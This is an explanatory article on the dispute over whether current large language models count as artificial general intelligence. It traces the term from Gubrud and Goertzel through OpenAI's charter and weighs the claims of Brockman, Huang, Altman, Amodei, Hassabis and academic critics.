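# Are current AI models AGI? The dispute among AI leaders since 2025

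## What AGI means and why the question arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly as broad a range of abilities as a human. Most AI systems of the 2010s did one job each, such as playing Go, sorting photographs or recommending films. An AGI would be able to do nearly anything a person can do by thinking, including tasks its builders never had in mind. But people who use the term disagree about how many abilities a system needs, how good it has to be at them, and which humans to compare it with.

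For years these differences mattered little, because no machine came close to AGI under most definitions. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, changed that. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman was giving a personal opinion. The company does not officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). His remark was still an odd reversal for a field that, after chess, Go and the first chatbots, had redrawn the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. Now, as Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the leading labs were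 trying to erase that boundary.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use is in a paper about war. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a nanotechnology conference, out of worry that machines able to run factories and armies without people would set off an arms race. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to pick up general knowledge, to reason with it, and to take over almost any industrial or military task for which one would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or to resemble a brain. They had to be able to replace people at work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The paper soon sank into obscurity, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen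 Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

The version of the term that caught on was coined separately around 2002, when two AI researchers, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, needed a title for a book they were editing on ways to build AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Friends sent suggestions, and the one that stuck, "artificial general intelligence", came from Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel and Pennachin objected that it implied existing systems were "weak", which seemed the wrong word for a chess computer as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used the phrase for a thesis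 about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

What these researchers wanted from the word was a contrast with the narrow programs of the day, each of which learned a single task. In the book Goertzel defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at their time of creation". There is no comparison with humans anywhere in that definition, and no mention of jobs. Legg's later and more casual version does bring people in: an AGI can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". (Which things, Kahn asks, and which people?)

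DeepMind's founders put AGI on the front page of their first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI made AGI its mission when it started in 2015. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People in the industry still argue over this definition.

In that phrase, "highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs close human supervision. "Outperform" sets the bar above the human worker, whereas Legg asks only for parity. "Most economically valuable work" bases the test on the labour market rather than psychology, which is closer to Gubrud's idea than to Goertzel's. Unlike some earlier definitions, the phrase doesn't mention self-understanding or explicitly require learning, so a system that learned nothing new after its release would qualify if it did the work well enough. The charter doesn't specify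 which humans the system must outperform, how to count "most" of the work, or whether physical work is included. If jobs such as plumbing and nursing count, a model with no body is still some way from meeting the definition.

OpenAI has not kept to this wording either. The mission statement in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a claim about minds again. The charter uses the term a dozen times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses it twice and does not define it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a private definition that was for a while in a contract with Microsoft and tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. The claim that OpenAI has or has not reached AGI "by its own definition"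 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which definition.

### Breadth, level and time

Much of the confusion goes away once one separates breadth of ability from level of ability. A pocket calculator has a superhuman level of ability but almost no breadth, since it multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any mathematician but can do nothing else. The first large language models had much more breadth but a lower level of ability. They could attempt a recipe, a sonnet or a few lines of computer code, but the results were usually poor. Musser uses these examples to show that the two dimensions are independent. Goertzel had made the same distinction years earlier, formally defining the "generality" of intelligence as separate from its "degree".

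If AGI requires only breadth, it has existed for some time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language". If AGI also requires a high level of ability, the answer depends on how high, and people now tend to set that level higher than they used to. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, which is AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Two people can therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

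A further difficulty is that a model can be at different levels for different abilities. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, described the abilities of current models as "jagged". A model may beat most people at mathematics or factual recall but do worse than an average person at learning from experience or understanding a social situation. Some researchers have responded by scoring each ability separately, but someone still has to decide how much a severe weakness in one ability counts against a great strength in another.

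Claims about AGI also differ in whether they describe existing systems or predict future ones. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was describing existing systems when he said in March 2026 "I think we've achieved AGI", although the test was an unusual one, whether an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", he was claiming know-how and implying a forecast, and his claim could be true even if no AGI existed yet. Once the speaker has fixed a definition, anyone can check a claim about present models against what those models do. Until a forecast's date arrives, the only evidence for it is trends and judgement. Even careful writers blur the two kinds of claim, as Musser does in summarising OpenAI's position at the Astra launch as being that AGI "may have arrived or become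 imminent".

### The technology in brief

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Predicting the next word is a broader skill than it sounds, because a network has to learn some chemistry to complete sentences about chemistry correctly, and the same goes for law, cooking and everything else people write about. For that reason Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much wider range of abilities. Language models show no clean separation between handling words and reasoning, unlike people, who may still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music after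 losing language to brain damage.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give it problems whose answers can be checked and reward the attempts that reach the correct one. The model can then use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one, which helps most in fields like mathematics and programming.

An agent is a model that acts through software, over many steps, towards a goal. A program called the harness gives the model the goal and a view of its surroundings, such as a computer screen. The model responds with an action, such as a click or a typed command. The harness carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the loop repeats until the job is finished or has clearly failed. OpenAI demonstrated Astra working as an agent. It formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while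 also booking a tennis court, and the company says it can lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return. Fried cautions that it "remains to be seen" how well Astra can do such work outside demonstrations without critical errors.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. These scores reflect both the model and its harness, because the harness determines what the model can see and remember. Benchmarks also quickly become too easy. In March 2026 Kahn described ARC-AGI-3, a new set of interactive puzzles in which an agent has to discover the goal, as a test of abilities still at the frontier of research. By September OpenAI had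 reported a score of 99.9 percent on it.

### The models in dispute

The argument over particular models goes back at least to March 2023, when a team at Microsoft published a 154-page paper on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* argued that it was reasonable to regard GPT-4 as an early form of AGI, though one that was "still incomplete". Microsoft was by then a major investor in OpenAI, and critics accused the team of hyping GPT-4 for commercial reasons. Altman was also more reserved, calling it "still flawed, still limited". A commercial motive does not make the paper's claim false, but one can accept that GPT-4 was an early, "incomplete" version of AGI without thinking it was AGI as the charter defines it.

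Since then the models have mainly become more capable and able to work unsupervised for longer. By December 2026 the strongest came from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* followed eight days later. According to Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), the new Astra costs 80 percent as much as the old one, the same price as Fable.

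| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Competence across many subjects in a single language model; the subject of the *Sparks* paper |
| December 2024 (announced), April 2025 (released) | o3 (OpenAI) | A reasoning model that could work at length on hard problems in mathematics and programming |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Quick answers and longer reasoning in one product, with software choosing between them |
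| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Direct work inside ordinary software; OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips; 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Solved two open problems in the physics of black holes; put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours |
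| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Better results on demanding tasks with less output text, at a lower price |

People draw four conclusions from this list. Some, including Brockman and Huang, believe AGI is already here, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. Others think it is close, perhaps a few years away, but that today's models still have serious weaknesses. Sceptics of the technology believe language models lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning from experience, and that larger models will lack it too. A fourth group would rather drop the term, arguing that nobody can define or measure it and that its vagueness helps companies sell their products.

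## The case that current models are AGI

Most people who think AGI already exists point to the range of tasks that current models can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, written in 2023 by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist and former director of research at Google, made a full early version of this argument about the ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude of the time. They acknowledged that these models were unreliable, inventing court cases and getting simple sums wrong. But the ENIAC of 1945 was also slow and unreliable by later standards, and people still count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could be programmed with loops and conditions to do very different calculations. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect that people will likewise come to see the models of 2023 as the first AGI.

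Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models differ from older, narrow programs in where their tasks come from. Engineers chose a narrow program's tasks in advance, and even a program trained for several tasks could do only those. Much of the labour went into labelling data for each one. A language model can take on a task from a description. One of the essay's examples is the "equiantonym", a pair of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A model that has not seen the word before has to learn the rule from the sentence that explains it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat it as a "meta-task", a single skill that covers any task somebody can put into words.

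They conclude that the models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and for which performance can be measured. This excludes tasks such as laying bricks, which can't be done in language, and probably comforting a friend, where success is hard to measure. "Competently" is also a modest standard if it covers a model that makes mistakes in simple arithmetic. So the argument establishes that the models have a broad range of abilities at a middling level. They would probably accept this description, since they recommend a scorecard with many dimensions over a single yes or no, and say that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence.

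Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish two kinds of critic. Prescriptive critics require AGI to work in a particular way, such as by manipulating symbols, whatever results it gets. Empirical critics predict that systems built like the present ones will fail, which tests can check. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply to the prescriptive critics that success on a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should write a better test. Philosophers were still debating that reply in 2026.

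The essay is weaker where it explains why people resist its conclusion. It lists distrust of metrics, loyalty to rival theories, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economy. Only the distrust of metrics bears on whether the claim is true, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede a good deal there by accepting that a model tuned to the questions on a law exam can pass it without being fit to practise law. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). He recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. That example is a good reason to distrust a forecast, but it is weaker evidence against a claim about a system that anyone can test in a browser.

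### "I know it when I see it"

On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He urged readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that AGI might be like pornography, which a US Supreme Court justice once declined to define, saying "I know it when I see it."

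Cowen did not expect much to happen as a result. He thought people would take a long time to learn to use AGI properly, and that share prices would hardly move because investors already knew AI was progressing fast. He was judging how intelligent the answers seemed, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as machines that outperform people at most paid work.

Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, which mixes two arguments with a good deal of personal abuse. He argued that Cowen had not engaged with any existing definition of AGI, such as the common one on which an AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can, and had not explained why o3 qualified when earlier models had not. He also cited errors that users had found within hours. Colin Fraser, another sceptic, found that o3 was about 87 percent accurate at adding whole numbers, which ordinary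 software does perfectly. Even Ethan Mollick, a business professor and AI enthusiast, would only call o3 "jagged" AGI.

The sums don't settle much, because many intelligent people would also get some of them wrong in their heads. The missing explanation is a more serious flaw, because readers who were already impressed by GPT-4, or who weren't impressed by o3, have only Cowen's impression to agree or disagree with.

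### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 four academics reached the same conclusion as Cowen and gave reasons for it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, Leon Bergen on linguistics and David Danks on philosophy and data science. They had spent a year discussing the question, according to Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the University of California.

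By their informal definition, a system has general intelligence if it can manage "almost all cognitive tasks" that are within a person's reach. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say people can still recognise clear cases, such as that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They ask for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, as well as depth, meaning strong performance within each field. The depth requirement goes beyond what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig asked for in 2023.

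Next they reject four common requirements for AGI. It need not be perfect, since experts have gaps even in their own subjects. It need not master every task, since no individual does. Humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but nobody counts this against their intelligence. AGI also need not resemble a human brain or surpass people. In each case, they decline to require of a machine what nobody requires of a person. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." This compares models with one person at a time. A model that knows less law than a judge and less chemistry than a chemist may still know more about the two subjects combined than either of them.

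Chen and colleagues hold that people should judge intelligence in machines the way they judge it in each other. People infer a colleague's understanding from conversation, conduct and solved problems, without looking inside the person's head. No single test decides the matter, but the evidence adds up. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what one observes. If a system does well in many unrelated fields, general intelligence is a candidate explanation, and it becomes a stronger one as the tasks get harder.

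They grade that evidence in three levels, which Johnson sets out. The lowest, "Turing-test level", takes in basic literacy and adequate conversation. At expert level they look for gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level calls for revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the lower two, and did not require the third, because hardly any human reaches it either. (In September GPT-6 Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers, as Fried reports, which is new research if not a revolution.)

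The evidence for the lowest level comes from an experiment at the same university. Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange text with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tried this with four systems. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* essay.) Each participant chatted for five minutes with another person and one of the systems at the same time, then said which was human. The researchers randomised the trials, registered their plan in advance and ran the test on two separate populations.

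| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instruction | 56 percent |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23 percent |
| GPT-4o | 21 percent |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human significantly more than 50 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and could not reliably tell LLaMa from a person. Jones and Bergen call this the first empirical evidence that any artificial system has passed a standard three-party Turing test. Chatbots had some success in looser settings long before. Kahn mentions one called Eugene Goostman, which officially passed a live competition in 2014.

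The lowest scores in the table make the test hard to use as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o could write working code and explain a contract, yet it scored about the same as ELIZA, whose rules mostly produced stock replies such as "Tell me more". The test measured how well a system passes for a person in a short chat, and GPT-4.5 had instructions to do that. This does little harm to the *Nature* argument, which rests mostly on the expert level, but the 73 percent result is a smaller part of the case than its fame suggests.

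Chen and colleagues then respond to a series of objections. They answer several by arguing that humans with the same shortcoming still count as intelligent.

Language models hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods with confidence. The authors answer that newer models do it less, and that people assert their own false memories and biases just as confidently. In the comments at Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi objected that the machines make kinds of mistakes that people don't. Another commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which subjects she knows less well, whereas nobody can predict where a model will go wrong. That is a serious complaint about relying on a model, but it is less clear that it bears on the model's intelligence.

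Models also need vast amounts of text to learn what a child picks up from a few examples. The reply to this objection is that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. This analogy works if intelligence means the abilities one already has. But François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills, as Kahn explains. The two chess masters differ in intelligence by that measure, so the analogy is less convincing for someone who shares his view.

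Another objection is that models have no goals of their own and act only when a user prompts them. The authors accept this, but argue that a system like the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers whenever someone asked and otherwise sat silent, would still count as intelligent. Will Conner, writing at Daily Nous, thought this argument too hasty. On one respectable view, being *generally* intelligent includes forming new goals when circumstances change and pursuing them adaptively, so an oracle might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

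The essay also rejects the objection that general intelligence requires a body. It argues that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations took nothing away from his mind, so insisting on a body is an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story's response to this passage is one of the sharpest comments on the essay. The authors defined general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, and some of those tasks involve moving about and handling things. Having chosen a human standard, they can't call it a bias when models fail to meet it. They could reply that their definition covers only "almost all cognitive tasks", or that controlling one's limbs isn't cognitive, but then the result depends on which tasks they leave out.

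### The premises under attack

Some critics dispute the essay's premises rather than the individual objections. In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus denies that general intelligence is a single thing that a system either has or lacks. The history of twentieth-century intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat it that way. In his view, human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the essay's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

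Chen and colleagues' position is compatible with some of this. They already deny that there is a sharp boundary, and by general intelligence they may mean only competence across most of these abilities. But if the abilities are separate, strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another, and someone has to decide which weaknesses matter. The three levels of evidence don't help with that decision, because they rank achievements by difficulty and don't identify weaknesses.

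Magnus also objects to moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that for many people means Commander Data or a superintelligence. He seems right about how the word sounds, but less so about its history. Goertzel and Legg wanted the term around 2002 for a contrast with narrow programs, whereas Magnus thinks people adopted it recently because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover every neural network. In the older sense, "AGI" and "general intelligence" mean the same thing.

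Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In a comment at Daily Nous, he imagines a gigantic look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed input. Nobody would call the table intelligent, even though all its outputs would be right, so he concludes that intelligence can't consist of outputs alone. When people credit one another with minds, they also know that the other person is human, grew up, went to school and has a brain like theirs. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would no longer be enough if you knew that a large team had spent years manufacturing imitation apples. He regards this as ordinary good reasoning, not prejudice against imitations.

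The look-up table is a counterexample to defining intelligence as behaviour. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, because that inference depends on how plausible the rival explanations are. Such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so GPT-4.5 can't be using one. Maudlin says the table's size is irrelevant, and for refuting the definition it is. His fruit example is a stronger objection. Developers trained these models on human writing, so humanlike conversation is weaker evidence of a mind when it comes from a model than when it comes from a stranger. That training matters less when a model correctly solves a problem nobody had solved before, because there was no solution to imitate.

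Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, and he said no. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call that a prescriptive criticism and tell him to propose a better test. Maudlin thinks no test of outputs could be good enough, so their disagreement is no longer about what the models can do.

### The claims from Nvidia and OpenAI

Industry leaders have used looser criteria. In March 2026, Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, based on a test proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth a billion dollars, and whether this might happen within five to twenty years. Huang thought it was already possible, though the company might be worth that much only for a while. Kahn quotes him: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." According to TechSpot's *Jensen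 Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026), Huang pictured software agents such as those of OpenClaw, a popular agent program, designing online influencers or running digital communities. Later in the same conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

The second remark doesn't quite retract the first. Almost no human could have built Nvidia either, so a system with no chance of doing so might still match an ordinary person, which is all that Legg's definition requires. Fridman's test is the bigger problem. It is harder than Legg's in one way, since most people will never found a billion-dollar company, and far easier in another, since a business can succeed with one good product and some luck, without the skills of a nurse or a historian. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, had earlier proposed a smaller version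 in which an AI turns $100,000 into a million dollars online. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted to show that AGI existed, but still thought it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist".

During 2026, Greg Brockman went from predicting AGI to saying that it had arrived or nearly had. In the spring he told Big Technology that the debate over how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". Later, in an interview recorded shortly before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told the newsletter Stratechery, "We're into the AGI era now" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). But he would not say which model had brought it in. He said it might have been the previous model, Astra or the next one, and that "somewhere in there" the models would cross most people's threshold. His answer leaves open the possibility that neither Astra nor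 its predecessor meets that threshold.

Brockman's plainest statement is "For me personally, I do think we're there." It comes not from that interview but apparently from the launch briefing, which he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) includes it among his remarks to reporters at the launch on 3 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), relying on the Washington Post, quotes him as saying "I think we're there" just after he had left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualifies.

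He hedged the claim at the briefing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports him saying that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and reasonable to call Astra the first model of that era. He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but said it had come in bits and pieces. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". To Siegler this makes it a marketing term, and it also makes the claim hard to attribute to the company.

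There is an argument inside all this, and it deserves better than the slogan. For about two years, Brockman told Stratechery, AI could use only those programs for which somebody had written a special connector, and many programs had no way to attach one. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard needs no connectors, so it can attempt whatever a person can do at a computer. This extends the case from 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed for language models any task that one can pose and answer in words, and Brockman can add the tasks that one carries out by clicking. He also wants the system to learn from its user and adapt, but doesn't mind how. If the model keeps notes in a file and reads them back later, that will do. (Whether notes are a substitute for learning is one of the main points that sceptics dispute.)

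Being able to attempt everything shows breadth, but OpenAI's charter also sets a level of performance. OpenAI has its own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, which TechRepublic noticed was missing from the launch materials for Astra. The omission doesn't show how Astra would have scored, but that result would have been the most relevant to the charter's definition. Reporters instead got scores in mathematics, cybersecurity and puzzle-solving. One expert made the general point to Information Age that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence.

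*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that three days after the launch, Huang responded to Astra by declaring AGI for the second time that year, in a post on X. TechSpot notes, with some irony, that Huang pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Nvidia sells those chips and has helped finance OpenAI. On an earnings call at around the same time, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. This is hard to interpret, because Goertzel and Legg coined the term to exclude systems that are good only at certain tasks.

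The table compares these claims. No two people in it applied quite the same test, and Huang used a different one each time.

| Speaker | Date | Model | Criterion | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | 2023 | ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA, Claude | Competence at nearly any task that one can pose in language and measure | Agüera y Arcas is a Google executive; Norvig used to work there |
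| Tyler Cowen | 16 April 2025 | o3 | "I know it when I see it" | None apparent |
| Chen and colleagues | February 2026 | Leading language models | Almost all human cognitive tasks, on the evidence one would accept for a person | None apparent |
| Jensen Huang | March 2026 | Agents such as OpenClaw's | Building a company worth a billion dollars, if only briefly | Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on |
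| Greg Brockman | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, or a model close to it | None fixed; stresses computer use and adapting to the user | OpenAI sells access to Astra |
| Jensen Huang | 6 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None stated | Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and has helped to finance OpenAI |

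## The case that AGI is near but not here

Most heads of the leading AI companies make a weaker claim than Brockman and Huang. They say that AGI is a few years away, or close enough that the exact date hardly matters, and they admit that current models lack abilities the term implies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all held some version of this view since 2025, although they have rather different criteria for AGI.

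### What Altman has said

At the start of 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" (as quoted by TIME). By 20 January, OpenAI employees had hinted at impressive new reasoning models, the writer Gwern Branwen had speculated that such models might soon automate AI research, and rumours had spread on X that the company had already built AGI in secret. That day, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations by "100x" and said OpenAI had not built AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

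The denial doesn't contradict the blog post, which claimed only knowledge of how to build AGI. But the post is harder to square with a comment by Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, who had written a few days earlier that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain".

By August, Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) connects the wider retreat from the term with GPT-5, which came out early that month and disappointed people who expected a breakthrough. The article also mentions OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which declaring AGI would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said OpenAI was playing down the term to avoid regulation.

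Altman still made ambitious predictions. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded that October, he told Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 had shown the first "glimmer" of AI doing new science and that GPT-6 might "really do it". He expected AI to run 85 percent of a sizeable division of OpenAI within a "small single-digit number of years", and one day to do his own job better than he could. These predictions don't use the term "AGI", and they are easier to check than most that do.

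Late in 2025, Altman proposed on the Big Technology podcast that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he added "okay, fine, we built AGIs" and described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think we have AGI and others don't. He wanted to talk about superintelligence instead, and suggested defining it as a system that would do a better job as US president, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI to help.

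By September 2026 Altman was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", Information Age reports. Axios reports that at a preview of Astra he said he expected it to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

Over these twenty months Altman came to think more highly of the models and less highly of the term "AGI". Evidence can explain his higher opinion of the models. He had said a year in advance what he hoped GPT-6 would do that GPT-5 could not, and Astra then contributed to new mathematics. His lower opinion of the term is harder to attribute to anything he learned about AI. When he told the podcast "we never defined that", he overlooked OpenAI's charter, which has contained a definition since 2018, and his own blog post from January, which assumed a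 traditional meaning.

Altman could have given a better reason for dismissing the term, which is that a single threshold became less informative as models became superhuman at some tasks but stayed poor at others. But he dismissed it in a summer when OpenAI's new model had disappointed people and the term still had legal force in the company's contract with Microsoft, and those circumstances probably influenced him. Commercial motives could also have led him to promote the term, though. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so by Walsh's reasoning Altman should have been promoting AGI.

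### What Amodei and Hassabis are waiting for

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The geniuses would be copies of a single model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and engineering. The model would have every tool a remote worker has, including a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It could work on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking questions when it needed to, as a good employee would. It would have no body, but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, alone or in teams.

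Copying mostly takes hardware, so the hard part is building the first genius. Amodei's definition requires much more intelligence than Legg's, and more than OpenAI's charter, which a system could satisfy by doing ordinary jobs well. The essay said that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei estimated that AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, as Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That would be between early 2027 and early 2028. This target is broader than the one in the essay but less demanding in any given field.

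Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he stresses "general". At the All-In Summit in September 2025, he called it "nonsense" to describe current models as PhD-level intelligences, as some of his competitors were doing. He said the models had some abilities at that level, but the same chatbot could get school mathematics or simple counting wrong if someone reworded the question. He also said they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what they learn in use without a new training run. A year later he still said that models lacked consistency, as well as original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

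To test for originality, he has proposed what people call the Einstein test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew before 1901 and see whether it could produce, without hints, the work Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes this version. Kanchwala describes another, in which the cutoff is 1911 and the goal is general relativity. The model would then have special relativity to start from but would need to produce a harder theory.

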